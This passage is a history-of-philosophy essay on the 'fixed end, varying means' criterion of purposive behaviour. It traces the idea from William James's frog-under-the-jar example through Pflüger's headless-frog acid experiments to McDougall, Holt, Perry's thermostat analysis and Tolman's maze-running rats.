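# Fixed Ends by Varying Means: A Criterion of Purpose from William James to Cybernetics

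## William James's criterion of mind

Behaviour is purposive, or goal-directed, when it happens for the sake of some outcome. A bird gathers twigs in order to build a nest, whereas a twig that falls off a tree has no purpose in falling. Philosophers call the study of such "in order to" explanations teleology. These explanations have long raised two problems. The outcome comes later than the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and we can't see an animal's aim directly. A popular way round the second problem is to change the circumstances and watch what happens. Under this varied-means criterion, behaviour is purposive when it reaches the same outcome by different routes as circumstances change.

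The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the classic statement of the criterion in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). His contemporary Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first laboratory for experimental psychology, in Leipzig in 1879, noticed the same pattern. As Cziko recounts in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, Wundt held that greeting a friend or eating an apple can take endlessly many physical forms, so a description in terms of muscles and forces misses what the person is doing. James used four small cases to turn this observation into a test.

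### Filings, bubbles, Romeo and a frog

When a magnet is brought near iron filings on a table, they fly to it. An onlooker who knew no physics might attribute this to love. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and stay there, never moving around its edge to reach the magnet.

Air bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water rise and join the air above, which again looks a little like longing. But if you hold a jar full of water upside down over the pail, the bubbles lodge under its closed end and stay there, even though moving a short way back down to the rim would free them.

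With nothing in his way, Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as an iron filing moves toward a magnet. If a wall separates them, he climbs over it or finds another way around, whereas a filing would stay pressed against the obstacle.

James's last case is a living frog at the bottom of the water, where the bubbles were. It needs air, so it swims straight up. When the inverted jar blocks its way, it explores, goes back down, finds the rim and comes out. This is the most useful of the four cases because it is nearly a controlled comparison. The frog and the bubble travel in the same direction, in the same pail and under the same jar, and they behave differently only at the obstacle, whereas Romeo differs from an iron filing in many ways, any of which a sceptic could use to explain the difference in behaviour.

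James wrote that the filings follow a fixed path, and accident determines whether it leads to the magnet, whereas the lover has a fixed end and can vary his path without limit. A little later he restated the contrast in terms of conditions, which makes it easier to check. When the conditions around lifeless matter change, the result changes, so the filings may end up on the magnet in one trial and on the card in the next. Anyone who inferred a goal from each result would have to attribute a different goal to the filings each time. When the conditions around an intelligent agent change, the agent acts differently but reaches the same result.

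As worded, that last claim is too strong. A frog under a jar clamped to the floor of the pail will drown however cleverly it searches, and some walls are too high for Romeo to climb. The agent reaches the same result only within some range of conditions. James's "indefinitely" leaves out this limit, and an exact definition has to specify the range.

### The two halves of the criterion

James concluded from these cases that "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment" is the mark of mentality in a phenomenon. He added that everyone already uses this criterion. We call sticks and stones senseless because they never seem to move for the sake of anything, and because they go wherever they are pushed, with no sign of choice.

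James's criterion has two parts. Pursuing an end requires that something stay constant across trials, and choosing means requires that something vary. A leaf in the wind fails the first part because it takes a new path every time with no end in view, while a bubble rising through open water fails the second because it reaches the same place every time without choosing anything. James required both, and he summarized the frog's performance as "the fixed end, the varying means".

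The meaning of "choice" is unclear here because James groups two apparently different processes under it. Romeo presumably sees the wall, thinks of a way over it and climbs, so he selects among options he has in mind beforehand. James's frog "restlessly" explores until something works, which looks more like trial and error that stops at success. The grouping is justified as far as the outward contrast goes, since both end up on the far side of the obstacle, but a theory of what goes on inside them would have to treat the two processes differently.

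James also held that usefulness alone doesn't establish mind, because a useful result might be the blind effect of whatever came before it. Digestion, secretion and the growth of plants are all useful, but most people take them to be automatic, and James saw no reason to disagree. His test requires that the same result still be reached when conditions change.

### How an end that does not exist yet can matter

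Romeo starts to climb before he kisses Juliet, so if the kiss explains the climbing, a later event seems to cause an earlier one. James used the traditional Latin terms *vis a tergo* for a push from behind, which is how the filings move, and *vis a fronte* for a pull from in front. He observed that nobody any longer believes that iron or air responds to a pull from in front.

Even for minds, James did not need to suppose that the end pulls the action from in front. He writes that in intelligent agents "the idea of the yet unrealized end co-operates with the conditions", so that the two together settle how the agent acts. The idea exists before the action. Romeo thinks of Juliet, then climbs the wall, then, if all goes well, reaches her, so every cause comes before its effect. He has the idea even if he falls and never reaches her. As "co-operates" implies, the idea does not determine the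 action alone. The wall, the ladder and Romeo's physical condition also help determine which movements he makes, so the movements differ from one occasion to the next while the idea stays the same.

McShea, in *Teleology*, agrees with James that no goal reaches back through time. But he locates the guidance in something large that surrounds the agent in the present, rather than in a thought, as James did. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound field its target gives off, and wherever the torpedo strays, the field is still around it to turn it back.

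A thought can play this part only if thoughts move bodies, and James believed they do so by nature. The philosopher Alexander Klein, interviewed by Marshall in *William James, Where All Consciousness Is Motor*, explains that for James every idea tends to bring about some action. James thought people don't act on all their ideas because rival ideas hold each other in check, as when the thought of a warm blanket counteracts the thought of getting to work on time. *William James and British thought* traces this view to his reading of the physiologist William Carpenter. Carpenter had described odd cases in which a dominating idea sets off repeated movements, and James generalized from them to all ideas.

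In his fifth chapter James tried to describe how this steering would work in a brain. He argued that the higher parts of the brain are unstable, which lets them respond to very slight differences in the surroundings but also makes them about as likely to do something crazy as something sane. He compared their performances to dice thrown forever on a table. Consciousness would load the dice in favor of its ends by strengthening the nervous currents that lead towards them and damping the others. James acknowledged that he could not explain how it would do this.

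His evidence that it does was indirect. The best-known piece is that burns, suffocation and starvation hurt, while eating and resting feel good, a match too neat to be luck. As Klein (2019) reconstructs the argument in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, natural selection can have produced that match only if feelings affect what animals do. Epiphenomenalists, who hold that the brain causes conscious states but conscious states cause nothing in the brain, reply that the match might be a by-product of some other trait that selection favoured. Klein thinks the pattern is too complex, and too uniform across people, for that. Even if Klein is right, the argument supports only the claim that pain affects behaviour, not the further claim that an idea of open air leads a frog down and round the rim of a jar.

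### What a tester can vary

James's examples run together three different experiments, which differ a good deal in how much they tell us.

Changing the starting point is a weak test of mind. Bubbles reach the surface from any part of the pail's floor, and filings reach the magnet from any side. If reaching the same end from different starting points were enough, James's bubbles and filings would meet the criterion as well as Romeo does.

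A tester can put obstacles in the way, such as the card, the jar and the wall. These distinguish the four cases as James wanted, but the result depends heavily on the choice of obstacle. James noted that a slight deflection at the start would have let the bubbles escape, so a tilted jar might have ruined the demonstration. The most informative obstacles are those that an agent can pass only by moving away from its goal, as the frog must swim down before it can go up. Michael Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) contains a recent version of the same test, in which a dog can get what it wants on the far side of a fence only by first going further from it. Levin treats the willingness to do so as a measurable degree of patience or foresight, whereas James wrote as if the frog had it and the bubble did not.

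The tester can also leave the surroundings alone and alter the system's own machinery. James reported that physiologists do not confidently credit a frog's spinal cord with intelligence until they have shown that the useful result stays the same after such a change, as when a headless frog that has lost one foot wipes acid from its skin with the other. In the fifth chapter, he wrote that removing a valve or bending a pivot turns an ordinary machine into a new one, which does the wrong thing as inevitably as the old one did the right thing. A locomotive will take its train even through an open drawbridge. An animal that has lost part of its brain, by contrast, behaves abnormally for some days and then gradually becomes nearly normal. James counted this as circumstantial evidence for a steering consciousness, though he granted that some of the recovery is only temporary inhibition wearing off.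 Changing the machinery is the most demanding of the three experiments because it tells against any explanation that rests on one fixed connection between a stimulus and a movement, but it does not rule out a mechanism with a backup connection.

Later writers use two terms for the behaviour such experiments reveal. Plasticity is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different paths. Persistence is returning to a course towards the end after a disturbance. In McShea's everyday example of persistence, someone sets out to post a letter, stops to pick up the newspaper, takes a phone call in the car, comes to a closed road, and still gets to the post office.

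### A sign of purpose, or purpose itself

James's sentence about the "mark and criterion" of mentality can be read in two ways, and people have quoted it in support of both. On the evidence reading, varied means are a sign that a purpose is at work. On the definition reading, having a purpose consists in using varied means, so once that pattern is present there is nothing further to find out.

James himself treated the criterion as evidence of mind. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, uses "mark" for this period to mean only a reliable indicator. He borrows an example from Bertrand Russell: a card in a library catalogue is a good guide to whether the book is on the shelf, but the card is not the book, and someone may have borrowed the book. In his second chapter, James recognizes that such a guide can mislead. He describes a man at a railway station who blinks when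 a cinder flies into his eye, throws out his hands when he stumbles, and runs for his train. The blink is a reflex, the run is voluntary, and throwing out his hands is something in between. James considers all three acts appropriate to the situation, and an observer who could not perceive the man's consciousness might be unable to classify them.

I think the fifth chapter settles which reading was James's. There he denied that a body considered merely as a physical thing has ends. An onlooker can say that the body will survive *if* its organs work in a certain way, but survival is then a hypothesis in the onlooker's mind. James held that "real ends" appear only with a consciousness that demands them. This view is incompatible with the idea that a pattern of movement amounts to a purpose.

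Others have since treated the criterion as a definition, sometimes attributing that definition to James. *Collective intelligence*, a 2024 review of problem-solving in cells and swarms, credits him with the view that intelligence is a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means. The review thus equates intelligence with an ability that James's chapter used as a sign of mind. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021) goes further and applies the idea to networks of chemical reactions. It counts a direction as a system's goal if the system's actions follow a pattern that takes it in that direction, and it keeps to that direction under a variety of circumstances. To exclude a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows it, however, the paper also requires that the system choose its direction, or at least appear to, and choice was the half of James's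 criterion that seemed to need a mind.

The two readings lead to different conclusions about the same facts. If a mindless device found its way round every jar and wall, it would be a false positive on the evidence reading, and enough such devices would make the sign worthless. On the definition reading, the device would have a purpose. The readings also differ when there is no wall and Romeo walks to Juliet in a straight line, so that nothing in his path distinguishes him from an iron filing drawn to a magnet. On the evidence reading, he has a purpose, but his movements haven't provided evidence of it. On the definition reading, his purpose has to depend on what he *would* do if there were a wall, so purpose can't be defined by observed movements alone.

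James could treat varied means as evidence of an idea in a consciousness that, as Klein tells Marshall, he regarded in his psychological work as non-physical. Many later psychologists and engineers had no use for such a consciousness in their science, but they could use the wall and the jar, which anyone can set up and watch. Their question was whether the contrast between a fixed path and a fixed end still distinguishes purpose without assuming a mind, or only distinguishes mechanisms that are hard to divert.

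## Headless frogs and the first dispute

When James cited the headless frog in 1890, physiologists had been arguing about it for nearly forty years. They wanted to know whether the brain is the only organ of consciousness, and they used frogs because a frog can live and move for some time after losing part or all of its brain. A frog's spinal cord runs up into the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain. Above that are the cerebellum, the optic lobes and finally the cerebral hemispheres. Experimenters cut at different heights, leaving their frogs with different amounts of nervous system.

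### Pflüger's acid experiments

The dispute began when the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger, in *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (1853), argued that the spinal cord feels and wills as the brain does. Earlier defenders of this view had pointed to how useful a headless animal's movements are. Pflüger thought this proved nothing, since a useful movement can be entirely unconscious. He wanted a test to distinguish a willed movement from a useful mechanical one that looks the same. He reasoned that a mechanism repeats the same movements whenever something sets it off, even if they no longer achieve anything, whereas a willed movement gives way to another once it can no longer achieve its end. Pflüger thus stated the varied-means criterion 37 years before James's *Principles*.

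Pflüger gathered several hundred frogs from around Berlin and cut off their heads below the medulla, leaving only the spinal cord. He laid a frog on its back and put a small drop of acetic acid on the inner thigh, just above the knee. The frog bent that leg, straightened the other and rubbed the spot with the back of its toes. He saw this 40 or 50 times, and the movement was always the same.

He then cut off the lower leg of another frog and put acid on the same spot. At first the frog moved its stump just as it would have moved the whole leg. It then became restless and made several useless movements, after which it "quite often", in Pflüger's words, straightened the irritated leg, bent the other one across and wiped the acid off with the sole of the remaining foot. Some frogs instead bent the thigh far enough to rub it against their flank.

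So Pflüger changed the limb but kept the acid and its position the same. In the frogs that succeeded, the result was the same even though the leg that had bent now straightened and the leg that had straightened now bent. In another version, he put acid on the right side of the back, and the frog wiped it with its right foot. When he removed the whole right leg, the frog used its left foot.

Pflüger admitted that the experiment does not work with every frog, but he did not count the failures. He thought a voluntary movement that the mutilated animal had never practised would sometimes fail. An unreliable reflex would also sometimes fail, so the failures are not evidence for either side. When a frog seemed unable to find the solution, Pflüger sometimes pressed its good foot against the irritated thigh, away from the acid, and let go. The frog then moved the foot to the right place and wiped.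 He took this to mean that he had shown the frog the way, but the foot's contact with the thigh might simply have triggered the wiping.

Later experimenters reproduced the main result. Klein cites an 1871 report by William Rutherford as evidence that the switch to the other foot survives the loss of the medulla, but Pflüger's own frogs already lacked a medulla. In his second chapter, James adds that many frogs pause after failing with the stump and before moving the other foot, "as if for deliberation".

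### Goltz's frogs

Friedrich Goltz, whose results appeared in 1869, left his frogs much more of their brains, removing only the cerebral hemispheres, according to James. Such a frog would often escape from under an inverted glass bell, as James's intact frog does from under the jar. Goltz had changed the surroundings as well as the animal, and the frog could still reach the air. James writes only that this happened "often", so we don't know how many frogs failed to escape.

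Klein calls this frog decapitated, which makes the result sound more astonishing than it is. According to James, a frog with only a spinal cord does not breathe and can hardly move from place to place, so it could not have done what Goltz's frog did. The glass bell experiment is therefore evidence about the optic lobes, the cerebellum and the medulla, but not about the cord.

Goltz also sewed up one of a frog's legs and laid the animal on its back. It still turned over, using quite different movements from the usual ones. James calls this frog "brainless", but since a frog with only its spinal cord stays on its back, this one must have kept at least some of the lower brain. James gives no failure rate. In a third experiment, which Klein describes, a frog without hemispheres hopped towards a window when Goltz irritated its hind legs. It went round a barrier, and when Goltz moved the barrier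 to block that path, it found another.

Goltz concluded that the hemispheres are not the only seat of intelligence in a frog. But he disagreed with Pflüger about the spinal cord, which he thought could not adapt. James suggested in a footnote that Goltz's beheaded frogs may have died before they had time to learn what he asked of them. James also cited later work by Rosenthal and Mendelssohn, who found that when a cut blocks the usual route through the cord, the reflex takes a new one. According to Rosenthal, the new route then works more easily with use.

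### The argument from the trigger

Pflüger's most important ally was the English critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, who repeated the experiments and added his own. James sets out the reasoning he shared with Pflüger by comparing the frog to a double-barrelled shotgun. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. If the wiping is mere machinery, acid on the right knee sets off the right leg as a trigger fires a barrel.
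2. A trigger fires only its own barrel. If the right barrel is empty, pulling the right trigger does not fire the left.
3. So if the wiping is mere machinery, a frog without a right foot will wave its stump and do nothing more.
4. Many such frogs go on to wipe the knee with the left foot.
5. So the wiping is not mere machinery.
6. If the frog moves in order to get rid of the acid, the switch is what we should expect, because failure leaves it dissatisfied and it tries something else.
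7. So the frog feels the acid and acts for the sake of removing it.

The comparison with a shotgun is the weak point, because it covers only one kind of machine. Suppose that each patch of skin connects to both legs, but that the connection to the opposite leg needs longer irritation to set it off. An intact frog would always use the near foot, because it would wipe the acid away before the other leg responded. An amputee would wave its stump, pause and then use the other foot, even if nothing in it wanted anything.

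Pflüger anticipated this explanation. He repeatedly put fresh acid on the same spot of an intact frog, and it kept using the same foot until the skin no longer responded. This is a good but incomplete control, because the intact frog wipes its skin between doses, while the amputee's irritation is continuous. The difference could matter, since James reports in his third chapter that weak electric shocks to a dog's brain can add up to a movement when they come one second apart, but not three. The amputee also has a fresh wound.

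In another experiment, Pflüger tickled a sleeping three-year-old boy's left nostril with a feather while holding the boy's left arm down under a pillow. The boy had always used the hand on the tickled side before. This time he tried to move his left arm, screwed up his face and then brought his right hand across. Switching hands therefore doesn't depend on an injury, at least in a child with an intact brain. Pflüger took the switch as a sign of dim consciousness during sleep. Someone who thought the frog's movements were reflexes could say the same of the boy's. Asking the boy when he woke up wouldn't settle the matter, because he might have felt the feather and forgotten it.

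The German philosopher Otto Liebmann supported the same side with an argument about mistakes. As James reports it, a slow clock obeys the laws of mechanics just as well as an accurate one, and it can't notice that it is slow or try to catch up. But when a man whose brain is out of order says that twice four is two, he at once becomes aware of an error. His brain obeyed the laws of mechanics even in producing the wrong answer, so Liebmann concluded that the man must be judging the answer by something else, the purpose his brain ought to serve.

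Liebmann is right that "slow" means nothing to an ordinary clock, because such a clock has no part that compares its rate with a standard. But he does not show that no machine could have such a part. His example also depends on the man's awareness of his mistake, which we know about because people can tell us. The nearest thing in a frog is its restlessness after the stump misses, and the two sides disagreed about whether that involves any awareness.

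### Lotze's trained spinal cord

The philosopher Rudolf Hermann Lotze had treated the headless frog as a mechanism before Pflüger's book came out, and Pflüger quotes him at length. Lotze's favourite comparison was coughing. If you ask someone how to get a foreign body out of the windpipe, he said, they are more likely to think of surgery than of a cough. In his view, the body comes with useful mechanisms that the mind did not invent and often doesn't understand. He also noted that a headless frog pushes at whatever pinches it, where a whole frog would flee. Pflüger replied that a whole frog also pushes if you hold it so that it can't flee. He added that even if one useful movement is unconscious, that does not show that all of them are.

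An inborn mechanism of this kind explains the first wipe better than it explains the change of foot. According to Klein, Lotze replied to Pflüger in 1853 that the nervous system had acquired these complicated reactions by training while the brain was intact, and that the cord could still carry them out after the head was removed. Consciousness might have helped to form the habit, but the headless frog would not need it to perform the reactions.

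Klein objects that headless frogs solve problems they can't have met before. His example comes from the English biologist Thomas Huxley's *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870). An experimenter lays the frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it. The frog raises its other leg into the same unusual position and wipes the acid off.

The objection works if the cord stores a list of particular movements. It works less well if the cord has learned something more general, such as how to bring a foot to any point the legs can reach. A person who has learned to scratch an itch can do it in a new posture. Lotze's proposal would then survive, but it would require the cord to have a flexible skill, which is much of what Pflüger had found remarkable. The proposal would also be hard to test without frogs that had never used their legs before the operation.

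### Huxley's automata

Huxley accepted that headless frogs adapt means to ends, but in his Belfast lecture *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he used them to argue that the spinal cord is unconscious. His evidence came partly from people. The Spectator discussed and rejected his argument on 7 November 1874, and described the kind of case he had in mind. A man whose spinal cord has been divided in the middle of the back can't move his legs and feels nothing if someone burns his foot, but his feet draw up vigorously if someone tickles his soles.

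Huxley inferred that a man's spinal cord is not conscious and that a frog's probably isn't either, since he expected vertebrates to be alike in this respect. If so, the headless frog makes its purposive movements without consciousness. He extended this view to whole animals and finally to people, which made it an early form of epiphenomenalism. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine.

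The human case is less decisive than it looks, because a patient who says he feels nothing in his feet is reporting only what reaches his brain. He would say the same thing if his lower cord had feeling of its own. Huxley admitted that he could not refute this by logic, but he saw no reason to believe in a consciousness that nobody could ever detect. Lewes replied in 1877 that even if damage to an organ ends a function, that organ need not be the function's only seat. Breathing stops when the medulla is destroyed, but it also needs lungs and blood.

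Lewes had been pressing his opponents with a dilemma since the 1850s. He expected to find any outward sign of feeling and will they chose in a headless animal. They would then have to accept that headless animals feel and will, or give up their grounds for thinking that whole animals do. In one experiment he cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front half, the forelegs crawled and the hind legs dragged behind. When he irritated the back half, the hind legs tried to crawl and the forelegs lay still. Lewes argued that if lying still proved that the hind legs had lost their will, it proved the same of the forelegs, which were still connected to the brain. Huxley avoided the dilemma by accepting that consciousness does not control behaviour even in a whole animal, the conclusion Lewes had thought nobody would accept.

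### James's verdict

James had sympathized with Huxley's position as a medical student, and in 1869 he began an essay in its favour, but he stopped because he could find no proof. In the *Principles* he quotes Pflüger, Lewes, Goltz and Liebmann only to show that they all rely on the criterion of ends and means, and he declines to say whether their conclusions follow.

In the second chapter James first described the frog's spinal cord as a set of machine-like arrangements, then softened the description. One reason was the work of Schrader, who operated very carefully and kept his animals alive for a long time. Schrader's frogs without hemispheres caught flies and buried themselves in the ground, which earlier experimenters had thought impossible. His work also makes the missing failure rates matter more, because a frog that does not switch feet may only be suffering from the operation. James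 ended by suggesting that all nervous centres are, or at least once were, organs of consciousness, and that even the spinal cord may have "some little power of will". He thought that evolution had probably made the cord more and more automatic. He offered this as the safest guess, not a result.

In the fifth chapter James explains why the frog's behavior can't settle the dispute between Lewes and Huxley. Both argue from the similarity between the cord and the brain. Huxley assumes that the cord is unconscious and concludes that the brain's intelligence may be equally mechanical, while Lewes assumes that the brain acts through consciousness and concludes that the cord does too. James remarks that you can "either level up or level down" in this way forever. He rejects the automaton theory on other evidence, including the fact that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate and fades when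 an action becomes habitual. This suggests looking for consciousness in the frog's pause before it changes feet, but a slow reflex would also produce a pause.

On the evidence reading, the experiments leave the main question open, because nobody can look for feelings in a frog's spinal cord to check whether the sign is reliable there. The experiments do rule out a single fixed connection between each patch of skin and one limb, whether or not the frog feels anything.

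The definition reading gives a more positive answer. A headless frog that wipes its thigh with one foot, then with the other or against its flank, is pursuing an end, and Lewes and Huxley could have agreed on this without settling anything about consciousness. But applying the definition requires more detail than the experiments supply. Pflüger does not report how often a frog must succeed, and three wired-in reflexes occurring one after another would seem to qualify as well as a real search. The leg held in the air is better evidence here than the amputation, because it is harder to explain with a short list of ready-made movements. A frog that only waves its stump raises the same difficulty as Romeo with no wall in his way, because its purpose depends on what it would have done in slightly different conditions.

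By the end of the century most physiologists had sided with Pflüger's opponents. Klein argues that mechanical explanations won because research on reflexes was going so well, not because of any experiment. In 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon published a laboratory manual in which students repeat the acid experiment. He told them that a purposive movement need not be an intended one, and that the frog was probably repeating movements it had developed before the operation. Lotze had given the same explanation, and Cannon offered no new evidence for it.

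## Purpose in behaviourist psychology

After 1900 psychologists took over the dispute from physiologists. The behaviourists among them had a new reason to value outward signs. They held that psychology should study what people and animals do, since nobody can observe another creature's consciousness. Between about 1910 and 1935 a handful of psychologists and philosophers, several of them at Harvard, tried to keep the frog's detour as a test of purpose without James's idea of the end.

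### McDougall's four marks

The British psychologist William McDougall opposed this project, but he drew up a useful list of things to look for. In about 1912 McDougall, in a chapter added to *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, named four marks that distinguish behaviour from mechanical movement:

1. The creature keeps striving when something blocks or deflects it, and stops only when it reaches its natural end.
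2. While the obstacle remains, the creature keeps changing the kind and direction of its movements.
3. The whole organism takes part, whereas in a reflex only a limb may move.
4. When the same situation comes round again, the creature usually reaches its end more efficiently.

James's criterion already included persistence and the variation of means, but not the other two marks. A headless frog that wipes its thigh with its other foot varies its means, but McDougall would probably have excluded it, because he gave the reflex movement of a limb as an example of what falls short of behaviour. It is harder to deny that the spinal cord improves with practice, given Rosenthal's results with rerouted reflexes.

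McDougall called all four marks "purely objective", meaning that an onlooker can see them. But he thought that calling behaviour purposive also implies an inner side, something like our own experience of striving. He therefore held the evidence reading, as James did. His main reason was that the same marks appear in the simplest animals and in people, so it would be arbitrary to give only people an inner side. Huxley had used this continuity to argue in the other direction. McDougall answered that if our sense of striving is an illusion, there is no point in asking what we ought to do. This is a reason to hope that he was right, and he granted that proving it would take a much longer argument.

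McDougall held that foresight comes in degrees, in reply to the objection that very simple animals seem unlikely to foresee anything. Someone with a tickle in the throat reaches for a glass of water with only a sketchy thought of the result, and even a careful plan leaves out most of the detail. He supposed that anticipation is vaguer in simpler animals, and that the simplest are in something like the state of a person writhing from a pain he can't locate.

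McDougall also gave the idea of the end a smaller role than James had. He pointed out that we can imagine many actions without any inclination to perform them, and that picturing one more clearly may put us off it. In his theory the idea only guides the action, and an inborn disposition to strive for certain things drives it. He accepted this disposition as an ultimate fact, much as a physicist accepts that a moving body keeps moving. In a later chapter he asked why an animal seeks a particular goal and answered, "Because it is his nature to do so." He defended this by noting that all members of a species seek the same few kinds of goal without learning them. That is good evidence that animals inherit their goals, but it doesn't explain what an inherited goal is.

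### Holt's question

Edwin Holt, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, gave up the separate inner side altogether. In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), he argued that the only scientific question to ask about an animal or a person is what it is doing. His example was a man walking past his window. "Walking past my window" is a poor description of what the man is doing, because he is on his way to the theatre. But he may be a journalist who is going only to get material for the society column. To find out, Holt would keep watching until he found the object or situation of which the man's movements are a "constant function", meaning that they depend on it according to a fixed rule.

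Holt's test was to ask what one could remove without changing the course of events. A river's course depends on the next lower piece of ground. It would stay the same without the sea, even though people say that the river flows towards the sea. A hen that sees a hawk and clucks to her chicks will stop if someone shoots the hawk or takes the chicks away, so she is responding to a situation that includes both. Holt changed the circumstances to identify the end, whereas James had changed them to find out whether there was one.

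Since a river also passes this test, Holt needed a further condition. He defined behaviour as a release of stored energy whose course depends on something outside the mechanism that releases it. A match sets off gunpowder, but the explosion then depends only on the powder. The hen uses energy stored from her food, and what she does with it depends on the hawk and the chicks.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes a thought experiment in which Holt built up purposive behaviour from reflexes. A swimming creature has a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other, so light makes it turn in a circle. A second spot and fin are then added, the other way round. When the creature turns too far one way, the light strikes the other spot, the other fin beats, and the creature swings back, so it swims towards the light. With a further reflex that responds to heat, it can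 approach a lamp without burning itself. Each reflex only connects a spot to a fin, but together they steer the animal in relation to an object some distance away.

Holt thought such steering was all there is to will. If a man avoids draughts, avoiding them is both his behaviour and his volition, and we need not look for a separate act of will behind it. This is the simplest form of the definition reading, and it allows even very simple machines to have purposes. A toy boat with a battery, two light cells and two paddles would behave like Holt's creature. Holt wrote that he knew of no such process outside living things with organized reflexes, but his definition doesn't exclude one.

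The removal test also fails when somebody is mistaken. If the theatre burned down an hour ago and the man hasn't heard, he will walk past the window just as before, so by Holt's test he isn't going to the theatre. Holt considered hallucinations, in which people adjust their bodies to things that aren't there, but he could only suggest that "in some sense or other" the things are there.

### Perry and the thermostat

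Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher who had studied James closely and became his first biographer, thought that Holt's kind of account left out the most important part of purpose. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), he examined a series of increasingly lifelike processes and asked whether anything in each happens *for the sake of* its result, by which he meant that it happens because it has that result rather than another.

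A mere tendency toward an end state is not enough for purpose. A sliding object slows down and stops, but the state of rest plays no special part in slowing it, since the same law covers every moment of the slide. Rest interests us only because it looks different. Perry observed that a candle flame does nothing to oppose a gust of wind. It goes back to its old shape because the original causes act as they did before once the wind drops. This return after a disturbance makes the flame a closer candidate for purpose than the sliding object, so the example matters for any definition that relies on persistence.

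Living things, by contrast, act against disturbances. A person coughs to expel a crumb and breathes faster when carbon dioxide builds up. Perry described such cases with the formula E + R = C, where E is the effect of the environment, R the organism's response and C the result. He called the process compensatory adjustment when C stays the same.

In growth, C moves through an orderly series. Suppose the environment contributes 1, 3, 5 and 2 in turn, and the organism adds 1, 0, −1 and 3. C is therefore 2, 3, 4 and 5, and it keeps rising until it reaches, say, 10, where the organism then holds it. Perry called this progressive adjustment. In preparatory adjustment, the organism acts before the disturbance arrives. When a bird starts south in autumn, its first wingbeats don't offset anything yet, but the completed flight offsets the winter.

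Perry then argued that some machines do the same. A governor on a steam engine reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast and lets in more when it runs too slowly. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the house gets too cold. Unlike the candle flame, each has a mechanism that acts against the disturbance. People designed these devices, but Perry thought this made no difference to how they work. He saw no reason why something similar could not have arisen in nature. Cyberneticians took up the same two examples a generation later, and Nahas finds some circumstantial evidence that they owed the idea to this school.

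Perry accepted that a thermostat adapts to its surroundings, but he doubted that it has a purpose. Given the rule E + R = C, the cold determines the response. The furnace comes on because the house is cold, and the warmth that follows does not help explain why. Perry argued that the warmth could explain the response only if the response depended on its result, happening when it led to the right one and not otherwise. If a builder accidentally connected the hot-air duct to the garden, the thermostat would keep running the furnace all winter while the house froze, without ever changing its response. James had made a similar point about the locomotive that takes its train through an open drawbridge.

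Perry didn't think the word "purpose" was worth arguing over. He wrote that it would not be nonsense to call a thermostat's set temperature good, since the heating works to maintain it. But he preferred to reserve the language of purpose for "plastic or modifiable adjustment", because something happens there that doesn't happen in a thermostat, and it needs a name.

### Docility

Perry called behaviour docile, in the old sense of teachable, if it improves by trial and error as a means to some end. In *Docility and Purposiveness* (1918), as Nahas recounts, he divided such behaviour into two parts. A higher propensity keeps the animal trying and determines what counts as success. A lower propensity is the particular act that the animal tries and then keeps because it works.

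A hungry cat in a box with food outside scratches, bites and pushes until it happens to press the latch, and after several trials it goes to the latch at once. The higher propensity is whatever keeps the cat trying until it is out, and the lower one is pressing the latch. If the latch had not opened the door, the cat would not have kept pressing it, so the result helps to explain the act, which it didn't in the case of the thermostat. The explanation relies on the results of earlier presses, so no later event has to cause an earlier one.

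Docility is a stricter requirement than James's, and in some ways too strict. Romeo may climb the first wall he meets without having improved at anything. James's frog tries one thing after another until it escapes, but if someone puts it back under the jar and it searches for just as long, it has not shown docility. One can avoid these results by requiring only that the creature *would* improve with practice, but then purpose again depends on more than its observed movements.

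The higher propensity raises another problem. Perry gave the example of someone hunting for a pin in a room that may not contain one. No pin is guiding the search, so the person must have something in him that fits a pin as a key fits a lock, but Perry never made clear what this is. Nahas complains that "higher propensity" stands in for words such as "trying" and "impulse", which a behavioural definition was supposed to explain.

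Perry was less troubled by this than a stricter behaviourist would have been. In a 1921 paper that Fixing Psychology's *The once and future behaviorism* (2014) quotes, he wrote that psychologists had dropped an old theory of the soul without neglecting any fact about mental life. He thought a sensible behaviourist would likewise drop the theory that consciousness is made of the elements people find when they look inward, but keep the facts. Perry thus allowed purpose to have an inner source, provided that one studies it through what the animal learns.

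### Tolman: is purpose seen or inferred?

Edward Tolman made docility a subject for experiments. He had graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, after reading some James, thought of becoming a philosopher. He later recalled that he took one course in philosophy with Perry and one in psychology at the Harvard summer school, and decided that he "did not have brains enough to become a philosopher" (reprinted in National Academy of Sciences, *Edward Chace Tolman*, 2024).

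Tolman's main book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), defines behaviour as purposive if it continues until the animal reaches a certain result (persistence) and the animal tends to select quicker or easier routes to that result (docility). A rat in a maze meets the definition if it explores until it finds food and gradually stops entering the blind alleys. Food is its goal if moving the food changes where the rat stops running and which routes it comes to prefer. Tolman applied the definition to large-scale behaviour, such as running to the food box, and mocked John B. Watson's behaviourism as a theory of muscle twitches. One reviewer welcomed the book because it let psychologists talk about purpose "without trembling from fear of metaphysical bogeys".

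As Nahas shows, Tolman changed his mind about what such a definition achieves. At first he criticized McDougall for inferring purpose from behaviour, and claimed to see it in the behaviour itself, as one sees that a path is winding. His student Zing-Yang Kuo objected that Tolman was making inferences too, since he had observed only a rat running and then stopping at the food, and had added the purpose himself. By 1928 Tolman had accepted this, but he denied that an inferred purpose has to be mental in the old sense, since he had not arrived at it by asking how anything felt.

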